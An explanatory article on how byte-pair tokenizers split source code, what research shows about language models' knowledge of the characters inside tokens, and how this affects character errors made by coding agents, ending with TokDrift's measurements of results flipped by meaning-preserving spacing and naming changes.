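# Subword tokenization and character errors in code-writing agents

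## How tokenizers cut up code, and how agents act on it

Subword tokenization converts text into tokens, the chunks of one or more characters that a language model operates on. The tokenizer, the program that does this, uses a vocabulary that reflects how often character sequences occur in a sample of text. Most other software works on exact characters. A compiler rejects a C program that is missing one semicolon, and a command shell given a file name with one wrong letter finds no file or a different one. This difference mattered little while language models mostly wrote prose, but it matters more in coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands on a computer, often with nobody checking each step.

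When an agent gets a character wrong, the cause may be tokenization, since the model doesn't see the spelling of a token directly. Scarce training data, a learned habit or a fault in the software between the model and the file can produce the same mistake. Telling these causes apart requires some knowledge of how a tokenizer splits a line of code.

### Why models use subwords

A model could read text one character at a time, or one byte at a time. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, the unit in which computers store text. In *TokEval*, a set of measurements for comparing tokenizers, Meister (2026) gives the extra computation needed for longer sequences as the main drawback of such small units. Much of that computation comes from attention, the step in which a model relates each position in the text to the others, because the number of pairs of positions grows with the square of the length.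 If tokens average four bytes, a 40,000-byte source file is 10,000 tokens, and reading it byte by byte would involve about sixteen times as many pairs.

Splitting text into whole words would keep sequences short, but no fixed list contains every word. In an example from University of Washington lecture slides, a placeholder for unknown words replaces "Milky" in "Milky Way". This problem would be much worse in code, since programmers coin new names in every file. Subword tokenizers compromise by giving common words their own tokens and breaking rare words into fragments. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Berglund and van der Merwe (2023) show in *Formalizing BPE Tokenization* that its tokenizer keeps "boat" whole but splits "vessel" into "ves" and "sel".

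The usual method for building such a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding (BPE). Philip Gage published it in 1994 as a way to compress data, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch applied it to machine translation in 2016, and GPT-2 made it popular. Its purpose is still compression. Pickled ML's *Finding Optimal Tokenizers* (2026) describes the goal as a vocabulary of fixed size that encodes the training sample in as few tokens as possible, and BPE as a greedy way to approximate it. Programming language grammar plays no part in that goal.

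### Byte-pair encoding: training and encoding

*Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes the two procedures that make up BPE, training and encoding. Training happens once, before the language model exists. It splits a corpus into bytes, counts adjacent pairs, and joins the most frequent pair into a new token, then repeats the counting and joining until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. This produces an ordered list of merges. Encoding happens every time text goes into the model. It splits the text into bytes and applies the merges in the same order.

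A toy corpus contains the snippet `f();` three times, `g();` twice and `h()` once, and no rule limits what may merge. The pair `()` occurs six times, `);` five times, `f(` three times, `g(` twice and `h(` once, so the first merge creates `()`. After a recount, the most frequent pair is `()` followed by `;`, which occurs five times, so the second merge creates `();`.

Merging `()` first also prevents training on this corpus from ever producing a `);` token. Before that merge, `);` was the second most frequent pair, but its count is now zero because every closing bracket is part of a `()` token.

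If training stops after two merges, the tokenizer can encode text using 258 tokens. The 256 single bytes have the IDs 0 to 255, following the standard character codes, while `()` has the ID 256 and `();` has 257.

| Text | Tokens | ID numbers |
|---|---|---|
| `f();` | `f` `();` | 102, 257 |
| `f() ;` | `f` `()` `␣` `;` | 102, 256, 32, 59 |
| `f(x);` | `f` `(` `x` `)` `;` | 102, 40, 120, 41, 59 |

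(␣ marks a space.) The first two lines mean the same thing in C or Java, but one is two tokens and the other is four, and they share only the number for `f`. An argument between the brackets breaks the call into single characters. A third merge would join `f` to `();`, a pair that occurs three times. That would make `f();` one token and leave `g();` at two, only because `f` is more common in the sample.

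In Berglund and van der Merwe's definition, the encoder starts with every symbol as its own token. It then finds the highest-priority merge that fits anywhere in the text, applies it at the leftmost place, and repeats until no merge fits. This procedure does not minimize the number of tokens. If the merges are b+c, a+b and c+d, in that order of priority, the string `abcd` becomes `a`, `bc`, `d`, although `ab` and `cd` would have covered it with two tokens. Two widely used implementations, SentencePiece and Hugging Face's, differ slightly in when they repeat a merge, but Berglund and van der Merwe proved that they produce the same tokens for any merge list in which the parts of each merge come from earlier merges, as in a list learned from a corpus.

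The procedure therefore gives exactly one token sequence for each text, the canonical tokenization. Other sequences can decode to the same text. With the toy vocabulary, `f` `()` `;` and `f` `(` `)` `;` are both non-canonical sequences for `f();`. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) treats the tokenizer as a pair of functions, one from characters to tokens and one back, and notes that there are exponentially many non-canonical sequences. Joining two canonical sequences does not always produce a canonical one. For example, `f()` encodes as `f` `()` and `;` encodes as `;`, but `f();` encodes as `f` `();`. A model writes one token at a time and may produce any of these sequences, since ordinary generation does not rule out the non-canonical ones.

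WordPiece and Unigram are two common tokenization methods related to BPE. WordPiece also builds its vocabulary by merging pairs of tokens, but while BPE merges the most frequent pair, WordPiece merges the pair that most increases the likelihood of the corpus under a simple model of token frequencies. The university course chapter *Tokenizers* derives this criterion. Unigram uses no merge list. It assigns a probability to each token in the vocabulary and splits a text into the sequence of tokens with the highest joint probability.

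### Pre-tokenization

Real tokenizers limit what may merge, which the toy corpus example did not. Before BPE runs, a fixed pattern splits the text into pieces, and no merge may cross from one piece into the next, so a token can be at most one piece long. According to *BPE Stays on SCRIPT* (2025), most of the complex patterns now in use are variants of GPT-2's.

OpenAI publishes its patterns in the source code of tiktoken, its tokenizer library. A copy on the website Glama has three generations of them in one file. Applying these patterns by hand to short pieces of code gives the following splits.

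| Text | GPT-2 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| `f();` | `f` `();` | `f` `();` | `f` `();` |
| `f() ;` | `f` `()` `␣;` | `f` `()` `␣;` | `f` `()` `␣;` |
| `f(x);` | `f` `(` `x` `);` | `f` `(x` `);` | `f` `(x` `);` |
| `.get` | `.` `get` | `.get` | `.get` |
| `getUserName` | `getUserName` | `getUserName` | `get` `User` `Name` |
| `1234567` | `1234567` | `123` `456` `7` | `123` `456` `7` |

BPE may still cut each of these pieces into several tokens, but the patterns rule some tokens out. No merge can join `f` to `();` under any of the three patterns, so the third merge of the toy example could not happen.

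The later patterns differ most from GPT-2's in how they handle punctuation. They let one symbol attach to the letters that follow it, so `.get` or `(x` can be a single token. *SuperBPE* (2025) dates this change to GPT-3.5 and presumes it was made to accommodate code. The GPT-4 and GPT-4o patterns also let a run of punctuation include the line break after it, so a semicolon and the line break that follows can be one token.

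Developers differ more in how their tokenizers split digits. GPT-2 allowed number tokens of any length. GPT-4 and GPT-4o cut digits into groups of up to three from the left, so adding a digit at the front moves the later boundaries. For example, `8080` splits into `808` and `0`, but `18080` splits into `180` and `80`. According to the docs.rs documentation for *tiktoken 3.5.1*, a Rust version of the library, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3 also group up to three digits, while Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 make each digit a separate piece. *BPE Stays on SCRIPT* associates single-digit pieces with better arithmetic. Meister tested a pattern that groups from the right, so that `1234567` becomes `1`, `234` and `567`, with boundaries where the thousands separators would go.

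Whitespace is the least intuitive part, and Python programs depend on it. When a line begins with four spaces and the word `return`, the GPT-4 pattern puts three of the spaces in one piece and attaches the fourth to the word, giving `␣␣␣` and `␣return`, so no single token stands for the four-space indentation. A tab also attaches to a word that follows it. Before a closing brace, however, a space joins the brace but a tab stays separate. Trailing spaces, which most editors do not show, form one piece with the line break after them.

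Long indentation would take many tokens if each space were a separate token. *Training and Evaluation of a Multilingual Tokenizer for GPT-SW3* (2023) explains that the developers of GPT-SW3, a Swedish language model, could reduce this number by adding runs of consecutive spaces to the vocabulary.

Computers usually store text in UTF-8, which uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter, a digit or an ordinary punctuation mark and two to four bytes for everything else. The straight quotation mark `"` is one byte (34). The curly opening mark `“` is three bytes (226, 128 and 156), and Python does not accept it as the start of a string. Byte-level BPE begins with all 256 bytes, so it can represent any character, but whether a character gets its own token depends on how common it was in the corpus. As *GPTF-8* points out, Unicode has room for more than a million characters and GPT-4o's tokenizer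 has 200,019 tokens, so rarer characters are split across several tokens, and a token may hold only part of a character.

A finding about one model's tokens may not hold for another's. Li, Deng and Nie (2025), in *TOKDRIFT*, compared the vocabularies of several models and found that even models in the same family, such as Llama 3 and Llama 4, often share less than half of their tokens. Some developers do not publish their tokenizers. Meister had to approximate the pattern behind Anthropic's Claude models from the token counts their interface returns, by submitting repeated copies of a string and checking whether the count grew more slowly than the text. The reconstruction suggests that Claude's pattern separates spaces, tabs and line breaks from each other, though Meister does not present it as certain. Tokenizers also change between versions. Anthropic warned in *Claude Opus 4.7*, its April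 2026 release announcement, that the same input could take up to about 1.35 times as many tokens as before.

### From ID numbers to vectors

The model receives the list of ID numbers. In the GPT-5 tokenizer, according to Pickled ML, 290 stands for the word "the" with a space before it. The model uses each number to look up a row in a table. Each row is a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the rest of the model. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) describes this vector as how the model perceives the token.

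OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models whose parameters anyone can download. Their vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, and each token's vector has 2,880 entries, so the table of vectors in each model holds about 579 million numbers. A second table of the same size converts the model's internal state into a score for every token when the model writes.

This process doesn't use the spelling of tokens. In the toy vocabulary, row 257 is `();` and row 256 is `()`, but at the start of training the two rows have no more in common than any other two. The model can learn that 257 is 256 plus a semicolon only from data that uses the two in similar ways or spells out their characters. Such data is plentiful for a token as common as `();` but may be scarce for a rare one. The extreme cases are glitch tokens, vocabulary entries so rare in training that models handle them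 abnormally.

Compilers and interpreters also split up code, starting with a lexer that divides it into grammatical units such as names, operators and numbers. As Li and colleagues explain, a lexer turns `x+1` into a name, an operator and a number, with or without extra spaces around the plus sign. It likewise turns both `f();` and `f() ;` into four units. Spacing does matter for indentation in Python, which the lexer has to report. People write a lexer's rules by hand to fit the grammar, and a rule such as "a letter followed by any letters or digits" covers names of any length. BPE instead uses a finite list of strings built from frequency counts.

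Tokenizer boundaries often differ from lexer boundaries. The GPT-4 pattern splits `x+1` where the lexer does, but in `x+y` it keeps the plus sign and the `y` in one piece. In an example from Li and colleagues, one tokenizer cuts `.factorial` into `.factor` and `ial`. Adding a space after the dot produces `.` and `␣factorial`, so the whole name is in one token. The space doesn't change what the program does, but it changed a wrong translation of the code into a right one.

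Meister measured how well tokens match grammar by parsing code in 15 programming languages and checking whether each smallest grammatical unit starts and ends at a token boundary. Among 19 small models trained the same way on mathematics and code but with different tokenizers, those with a closer match tended to score higher on a set of short Python tasks (a rank correlation of 0.61). Meister attributes this correlation to how the vocabularies handle line breaks, so it is weak evidence that matching the grammar helps in general.

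### Where the characters are lost

Tokenization usually preserves every character of the text. OpenAI's tiktoken documentation describes BPE as "reversible and lossless". Each ID stands for a fixed string of bytes, and joining these strings in order restores the original text. In symbols, decode(encode(s)) = s for every text s. The reverse, encode(decode(t)) = t, holds only if the token sequence t is canonical.

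There are exceptions, and some are bad for code. Meister lists three sources of loss: normalization, which replaces one way of writing a character with another that looks the same; "unknown" tokens; and whitespace handling. Three of Meister's own tokenizers had a worse defect. The training software had included only the single bytes that occurred in an English sample, so 32 of the 256 were missing, and none of the three vocabularies had any token containing an opening brace `{`. Encoding deleted the missing bytes without warning. One of them was the carriage return, which Windows files have at the end of every line and which appeared in about 3% of the code documents in Meister's test data.

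If a tokenizer's vocabulary includes every byte and the tokenizer does not normalize text, the token IDs preserve any tab in the input. If the model then treats the tab as four spaces, the error is the model's, because it had to infer the token's spelling from training. Decoding is also a plain lookup, so a wrong character in the output means that the model chose a wrong token. When an agent has damaged a file, a developer can decode the agent's input tokens and compare the result with the original file. If they match, the encoding is not at fault.

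### The loop of a coding agent

In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka defines an agent as a loop that calls a model repeatedly inside an environment, and calls the software that manages the model's tools, prompts and state the harness. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a harness in this sense. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the model fixes a failing test by running the tests, reading the error, searching for the relevant files, reading and editing them, and running the tests again.

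*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's agent, with more detail about tokens. The harness assembles a text prompt, which the service running the model converts into ID numbers. The model produces new ID numbers, and the service converts them back into text. If that text is a request to use a tool, such as a shell command, the harness carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. The cycle ends when the model writes a message to the user instead. The harness handles only text, and the token boundaries are normally hidden from both it and the user.

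Exact characters matter at every stage of this loop. When the agent reads a file, the model has to work out from the tokens whether a line begins with a tab or spaces, and whether a quotation mark is straight or curly. When the agent edits a file, many tools make the change only if the model first reproduces the old text character for character. In one of Bolin's examples, the request to display a file is written in JSON, a common data format, and stored as a string inside a larger piece of JSON, so every inner quotation mark has a backslash before it. Either the model or the harness has to add and remove each backslash at the right layer.

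Commands leave the least room for error. `rm -r build/*` deletes the visible contents of the folder `build`. With a space before the asterisk, the same command deletes the folder itself and everything visible in the current directory, and the shell reports no problem.

The result of a command comes back as text, which the model also reads through the tokenizer. A compiler error usually identifies the line, so the model can try again. But a misspelled path in a command that creates a file causes a silent failure. The command creates the file under the wrong name without an error, and the agent continues as if the step had succeeded.

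In long sessions, the model can also lose access to the exact text of a file it has read. Each call to the model includes the history so far, but the model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, so near the limit both Codex and Claude Code replace the history with a shorter version. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, the shorter version is a summary that keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code. The summary may well omit the exact text of a file, and a model that then edits the file without rereading it has to reconstruct the characters from what is left. The harness also adds a note when a file that the model read earlier has changed on disk.

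## What models know about the characters inside a token

Knowing how its tokens are spelled helps a model reproduce the exact text of a file. Researchers mostly test this knowledge with short questions about English words, and these questions require four abilities. The spelling and editing questions below come from *CUTE* (2024), a benchmark by Edman, Schmid and Fraser. The counting and locating questions come from *CharBench* (2026), by Uzan and Pinter.

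| Ability | Test question | Answer | Similar step in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling out | Spell out the word "there" | t h e r e | Reading an unfamiliar abbreviation letter by letter |
| Counting | How many times does "s" appear in "mississippi"? | 4 | Checking that brackets balance |
| Locating | At which index does "e" first appear in "cheese", counting from 0? | 2 | Finding the column that a compiler error names |
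| Editing | Add "b" after every "e" in "there" | thebreb | Inserting a missing quotation mark |

A model can be good at one of these and bad at another, so a single score for "character understanding" means little.

### How a model can learn spelling without seeing letters

*What do tokens know about their characters* (Kaushal and Mahowald, 2022) measured how much a token's vector comes to reflect its letters during training. The paper used probes, small classifiers that read one property off a model's vectors, to predict from a token's vector whether the token contained a given letter. It reported a score of 93.7 for GPT-J, an open model from 2021, where guessing would score about 50.

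That figure is probably too high. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, argue that it covers only the letter z. They measured 84.0% for GPT-J and 75.5% for GPT-2 when they averaged over the whole alphabet and balanced long and short tokens. So the vectors contain a good deal of spelling information, but not all of it.

Models could learn some of what they know about a token's characters from text that spells words out, such as "t h e", or from alphabetical lists. Common tokens should then be the easiest to probe, but Kaushal and Mahowald found that they were not. Grammar seems to help. About 12% of English words contain a "y", but 85% of adverbs do, so a vector that marks a token as an adverb also indicates that it is likely to contain a "y".

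Kaushal and Mahowald's other explanation is that tokenizers split related strings in different ways. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists how GPT-4's tokenizer splits variants of "strawberry". The bare word is `str` `aw` `berry`. After a dot, as in a method call, the first token becomes `.str`, and after an underscore it becomes `_str`. In capitals after a single quotation mark, the word becomes `'S` `TR` `AW` `B` `ERRY`. When these sequences appear in similar contexts, the model has evidence that their spellings are related. Rabe and colleagues emphasize the difficulty this creates, however. The variants they list use 22 different tokens, and the model has to learn the spelling of each one.

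Sato and Sasano tried to separate the sources of models' character knowledge by training small models from scratch and changing the text or the tokenizer. With ordinary web text and BPE, the probes reached 66.7%. When the researchers replaced every letter with a random one, so that no real words remained, the probes still reached 58.2%. With whole words as tokens, the same scrambled text gave exactly 50%, so the difference must come from BPE itself.

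The toy vocabulary with `()` and `();` shows how this is possible. In canonical text, `;` never directly follows the token `()`, because the encoder would have merged them into `();`. The characters at the edges of tokens therefore affect which tokens can be adjacent, and a model can learn about those characters from the pairs that never occur.

Spelling rules contribute too. English words rarely begin with "ck", for example, so the start of a word limits what can come next. Sato and Sasano cut words into fixed pieces of three letters, which removes the effect of merges. Probes on pieces from the start of a word did no better than chance (50.1%), while probes on later pieces reached 80.3%. Word endings mattered less; removing those such as "-ly" and "-ed" from the training text lowered accuracy by 3.9 points.

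All of these probes tested tokens made of letters. A token such as `);` has no word ending and follows no English spelling rule, so the model has fewer clues to its characters. But such tokens are short, and Sato and Sasano found short tokens easier to probe, with an accuracy of 80.4% for tokens of up to three letters and 62.3% for those of seven or more.

### Where in the network the letters appear

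A language model passes its vectors through a stack of layers before it predicts the next token. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, looked for the layers in which a token's spelling becomes available. They gave four models of about 7 billion parameters a few examples, such as "hello : h e l l o", followed by a single token of at least five lowercase letters. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.4% of its tokens without a mistake, and Amber-6.7B, which has the smallest vocabulary of the four, spelled 58.9%.

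Hiraoka and Inui then trained probes to predict the letter at each position. Probes on the token's input vector identified the first letter more than 80% of the time in every model but Amber, and were less accurate at each later position. Probes on the upper layers, applied while the model was spelling out the word, identified the letters at all positions almost perfectly. In the layers between, accuracy fell and then jumped, which Hiraoka and Inui call a "breakthrough". The jump came a little before the middle of the network in LLaMA3-8B. In three of the four models, it coincided with the layer where attention to the token being spelled was strongest.

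They interpret this to mean that the model reconstructs the spelling letter by letter as it writes, rather than reading it from the input vector. Spelling would then be a learned routine that might not help the model reverse a word or insert a letter. This is plausible, but the probes on upper layers had an easier task than those on the input vector. Just before the model writes a letter, its last layers have to contain that letter in some form, and the letters already written narrow down the choice. The jump in probe accuracy may therefore show where the model forms its answer rather than where it stores its knowledge of spelling.

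Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, avoided this problem by also probing a word inside a sentence that contains no question about the word. They tested 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In all of them, the word's own tokens carried information about its first, last and most frequent letters. About 70% of this signal was already in the input vectors, and it did not grow reliably with model size.

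When a prompt asked about the word, a second signal appeared in the later layers, and this one did grow with model size. Larger models seem to be better at working with spelling on request, rather than storing more of it. Acharya and colleagues' probes could not read a word's length from its tokens, beyond what could be predicted from its letters. That information appeared only after a prompt asked for it. Counting therefore seems to take computation even when the letters are available, although a linear probe like theirs can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

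### Spelling a word and editing it

CUTE showed how large the difference between spelling and editing could be. Edman and colleagues tested models that were popular in 2024 on 14 types of question. The models had 7 to 132 billion parameters and included Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Command-R+. The letter tasks used the 1,000 most frequent English words of at least three letters, most of which are single tokens, and each prompt included four worked examples. Most tasks also had a word version. For example, one task asked models to delete every "e" from "there", and its word version asked them to delete every "the" from a sentence. If a model succeeded with words but failed with letters, it had evidently understood the instruction.

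Most models spelled words out very well but did much worse when asked whether a word contained a certain letter, even though the correct spelling would seem to provide the answer. Command-R+ was 72.8 points less accurate at inserting letters into a sequence than at inserting words. Deleting letters was easier, and it got 72% of those questions right. Most models did no better than chance at choosing which of two words was closer in spelling to a third.

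Edman and colleagues also replaced the words with random strings of consonants such as "fxqg". BPE has no long tokens for such strings, so the average token shrank from 5.4 characters to 1.6. The models did as well as before or better on every task except joining spelled-out letters back together. This is good evidence that long tokens caused part of the difficulty, because the task stayed the same and the strings were, if anything, less familiar. *Byte Language Models* (2026) also supports this, reporting scores close to 100% on these tasks for models that read bytes.

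The exception was that a model given the letters "c q n r w" sometimes answered "conquer". Each letter was visible, but the model still replaced the string with a word more common in its training data. A coding agent that "corrects" an odd variable name to a familiar one makes the same kind of mistake, and a different tokenizer would not necessarily prevent it.

### Counting letters and finding their positions

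CUTE used mostly single-token words, so it could not show whether the way a tokenizer splits a word affects the answer. Uzan and Pinter built CharBench to test this. They sampled 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from a text corpus, with equal numbers of each length, and generated questions whose answers a one-line program can check. In two of the four tasks, the model counts how often a letter occurs or how many different characters the string has. In the other two, it gives the index of a letter's first or last occurrence. The prompt told the models to answer with only a number, so they could not spell the string out first.

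| Model (% correct) | Occurrences of a letter | Different characters | First position | Last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89 | 66 | 65 | 63 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83 | 47 | 43 | 27 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 79 | 52 | 29 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75 | 57 | 58 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81 | 45 | 54 | 41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62 | 43 | 34 | 21 |
| Mistral-7B | 72 | 31 | 21 | 16 |
| Average | 77 | 48 | 44 | 32 |

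Counting how often a letter occurs in a word was the easiest task, but the scores probably overstate the models' ability. Most letters in a short word occur only once, so a model that always answers "1" will often be right. That may be how Mistral-7B beat a model ten times its size on this task while coming last on the other three. Similarly, models were better at counting the distinct characters in a word when few characters repeated, as they would be if they answered with the word's length.

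Uzan and Pinter then calculated how strongly correct answers correlated with properties of each word and its tokens. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and a negative correlation means accuracy tends to fall as the property increases. These are the values for GPT-4o, the best model in the test.

| Task | Word length | Correct answer | Number of tokens | Characters per token | Length of the token with the letter |
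|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrences of a letter | −0.10 | −0.34 | 0.01 | −0.08 | n/a |
| Different characters | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.18 | n/a |
| First position | −0.14 | −0.17 | 0.06 | −0.16 | −0.25 |
| Last position | −0.18 | −0.13 | 0.02 | −0.19 | −0.26 |

When GPT-4o counted a letter, the number of tokens had almost no effect on its errors, and their average length had very little. The true count mattered most, with more errors the more often the letter occurred. When the task was to give a letter's position, the best predictor of errors was the length of the token containing the letter. This makes sense, because locating a letter requires information about the order of the characters inside the token as well as which characters it contains.

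The effect is modest, as a correlation of −0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in correct answers. Its strength also varies between models. DeepSeek-V3's errors on first positions depended much more on how far into the word the letter stood (−0.54) than on the length of the token (−0.29), and for Mistral-7B token length hardly mattered.

### The r's in "strawberry"

People commonly blame tokenization for models' notorious answer that "strawberry" has two r's. *The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues, 2025) also blames tokenization, calling it "a fundamental limitation". However, Uzan and Pinter cite *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) among the works that found tokenization insignificant for such tasks.

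CharBench found almost no relationship between how a word is split into tokens and how hard its characters are to count, which suggests that the split into `str`, `aw` and `berry` isn't the whole explanation for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". The correct count is 3, which makes the word a hard case however a tokenizer splits it. Most models in CharBench also tended to undercount.

Tokenization may still contribute to counting errors. Every model in CharBench read tokens, so the correlations can only compare different ways of splitting a word, and cannot show how well the same models would count if they read single letters.

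*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of models with 2 to 9 billion parameters as they counted. The test used 10,000 questions with answers split equally among one, two and three, so always answering "1" gave no advantage. Accuracy fell to about 33%, which is chance level. The Gemma and Qwen models nearly always answered "1", and the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. Yet probes recovered the correct count from the last token of the word more than 80% of the time. The final layers then shifted probability away from the correct answer and towards the model's default. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models encode the correct count but fail to use it in their answers.

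A probe may predict how many times a letter occurs in a word from the word's length, since only a fairly long word can contain the same letter three times. Acharya and colleagues found this flaw in their own first counting test, where length alone predicted 44% of the answers, compared with 31% for always giving the most common answer. After they removed this shortcut and two others, probes on most of their models still beat the best remaining guess, by up to 26 points. So some information about counts is present, but probably less than Datta and colleagues' figures suggest.

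Rabe and colleagues tested the effect of missing spelling more directly by adding the spelling of each token to a small model's input vectors. Its accuracy at counting letters rose from 12.6% to 27.4%, so missing spelling was part of the problem, but the model still got most questions wrong. Training also matters, since Cosma and colleagues found that models acquired the skills needed for 19 artificial character tasks suddenly and late in training. A subword tokenizer evidently makes these skills slow to learn, but not impossible.

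Tokenization explains why counting letters is hard for a language model, but it doesn't explain well which wrong answer a model gives. That seems to depend more on the true count and on the model's default answer when it is unsure. The famous prompt is no longer a useful test. Rabe and colleagues note that many models have improved on it, but that recent ones still get small variations wrong.

### Newer models, reasoning and code

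The CUTE and CharBench scores are out of date as a guide to current models, because both benchmarks tested models from 2024 or earlier. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight downloadable models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on six tasks. Four of the tasks were finding a string's length, checking whether it contains a letter, checking whether it is a palindrome, and picking the longest of several strings. On these four, models with at least 27 billion parameters scored 90% or more in 25 of 32 results, with four worked examples in the prompt.

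Scores for the strongest commercial models are harder to find. Larni and colleagues left these models out, and Uzan and Pinter excluded proprietary models whose tokenizers are not open. The published benchmarks do not show how reliable today's best models are, and these models may not fail as GPT-4o did.

SyntaxBench also tested whether models could give the length of an English word without step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. This drop does not clearly show that the tokenizer is to blame, as Larni and colleagues claim, because words with more tokens are usually longer and rarer. If the problem were that tokens hide letters, one-token words should have been the hardest, since they have the most letters per token. The comparison with random strings of the same length is more convincing. Random strings have shorter tokens,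 and models did better on them than on English in 23 of the 25 comparisons with a statistically significant difference. The other 172 comparisons showed no significant difference.

Step-by-step reasoning should help, because a model that first spells a word out letter by letter makes each letter a separate token. It can then count those tokens instead of relying on what it has learned about the original one. The model can still misspell the word or miscount the letters. In SyntaxBench, accuracy on words of six or more tokens was 75% with reasoning and 46.2% without it.

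Reasoning did not always help. For Gemma4-31B it made almost no difference on the four easier tasks. With reasoning, Qwen3.6-27B's score on recognizing palindromes rose from 91.9% to 95.5% when the prompt had no examples, but fell from 95.2% to 88.6% when it had four. In *SubTokenTest* (2026), Hou, Hu and Zhang found that large reasoning models made fewer character errors but needed many more tokens. Performance rose with reasoning effort up to a point and then declined.

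Some tasks remained hard in any mode. On edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one string into another, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B reached 89%, while no other model exceeded 43%. Larni and colleagues also asked for the text between two character offsets in a document. The English documents averaged 2,128 characters. The best model got 6.75% right, and the others were at or near zero. An agent would face this task if a tool reported an error by its offset in the file. A single line of code solves it, and Larni and colleagues recommend leaving such operations to a program.

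A model that uses a code tool can still make character errors, because it usually has to copy the string from its prompt into the program. In *StringLLM* (2024), three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters wrote programs to solve string problems. Without extra training, they got only 14% to 22% right on random strings and 32% to 53% on hashes, the long strings of seemingly random characters that software uses to identify data. Copying errors may explain some of these failures, but the models are old and small, and some of the programs were surely just wrong. An agent can avoid copying errors by having the program read the string from the file.

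### Strings that are not words

Hashes and random strings are about the most code-like inputs in these tests. Hiraoka and Inui used only lowercase letters, Larni and colleagues drew their random strings from a to z, and Uzan and Pinter restricted CharBench to English. CUTE's successor, *EXECUTE* (2025), added more languages. Hou and colleagues tested more practical tasks, such as following a map drawn in text characters or reading a structured table, where the position of each symbol matters. None of these benchmarks covers tabs and spaces, straight and curly quotation marks, or the number of closing brackets at the end of an expression.

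Character benchmarks such as CharBench measure something narrower than what a coding agent needs, and partly something different. An agent seldom has to count letters, but it constantly has to copy names, which it can sometimes do without knowing how they are spelled. If a file contains the name `factorial` as a certain sequence of tokens, the model can reproduce it by writing the same tokens again. A model that fails CharBench may therefore still copy code correctly. Spelling matters when the name needs different tokens in its new place, for example after a dot, in capitals or inside a quoted string. The model then has to produce a token sequence that may not appear in the file, and it can only do that correctly if it has learned that both sequences spell the same name.

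## How spacing and naming change the tokens of a program

Adding optional spaces to a program or writing its names in a different style does not change how a compiler treats it, but it usually changes the tokens. A model that has learned how those tokens are spelled should answer much the same for either version. TokDrift tests this on nine models. Li and colleagues released the paper in October 2025 and presented it in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

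### Rewrites that keep the meaning

Li and colleagues wrote 24 rules for rewriting Java and Python code. Six of them convert names from the language's usual style to a less usual one, such as all capitals. Java programmers usually write variable names in camelCase (`sortedLst`), and Python programmers usually use snake_case (`sorted_lst`).

The other 18 rules each insert a space between two neighbouring grammatical units, at least one of which is an operator. Brackets, dots and semicolons count as operators here. Most rules cover one frequent combination, such as a dot followed by a name. The broadest inserts a space after every operator that comes before a name or another operator.

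| Change | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|
| camelCase to snake_case | `␣sorted` `L` `st` | `␣sorted` `_lst` |
| snake_case to camelCase | `␣input` `_clip` `board` | `␣input` `Clipboard` |
| snake_case to capitals | `␣triangle` `_area` | `␣TRI` `ANGLE` `_AREA` |
| Space before a colon | `␣main` `():⏎` | `␣main` `()` `␣:⏎` |
| Space after a dot | `.factor` `ial` | `.` `␣factorial` |

(⏎ marks a line break.) In the last row, the space keeps the dot from attaching to the name. The vocabulary has a token for `␣factorial`, which also occurs in ordinary English.

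This space turned a wrong translation into a right one. Given the original code, the model named its factorial function `comb` but later called it as `combin`, so the translated program failed. Neither name resembles "factorial", so the space affected the output less directly than by correcting a misspelling of that word. We can't tell from one case whether another harmless edit would have done the same.

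### Measuring flipped answers

The eight benchmarks in TokDrift contain 1,546 tasks, 774 with Java input and 772 with Python input. In some tasks, the model fixes a bug or translates a program into the other language. In others, it describes a program in words and then recreates it from that description. Every task therefore ends with code that Li and colleagues could run against tests.

The nine models are three sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. They range from 1.3 billion to 70 billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024. The models always wrote the most probable next token, so repeating a prompt should give the same answer.

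Accuracy, the percentage of tasks solved, can stay the same even when individual results change. Suppose a model solves 120 of 200 tasks, and a rule then alters the code in 160 of the 200. On the altered version, the model fails 8 tasks it had solved before and solves 8 it had failed. Accuracy is still 60%, although 16 results have changed.

Li and colleagues therefore defined sensitivity as the percentage of altered programs for which the result flips in either direction. In the invented example it is 16/160, or 10%. In symbols,

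sensitivity = (1/|X′|) · Σ |Y_after(x) − Y_before(x)|,

where X′ is the set of programs that the rule alters, the sum runs over every program x in that set, and Y is 1 if the model's answer passes all tests and 0 otherwise. An answer that changes from one wrong program to another does not count as a flip.

### How often the answers flipped

In the October 2025 version of the paper, average sensitivity was 9.26% for the naming rules and 8.29% for the spacing rules. The naming rules changed accuracy, averaged over the nine models, by only −0.85 to +0.32 percentage points, so the flips mostly cancelled out.

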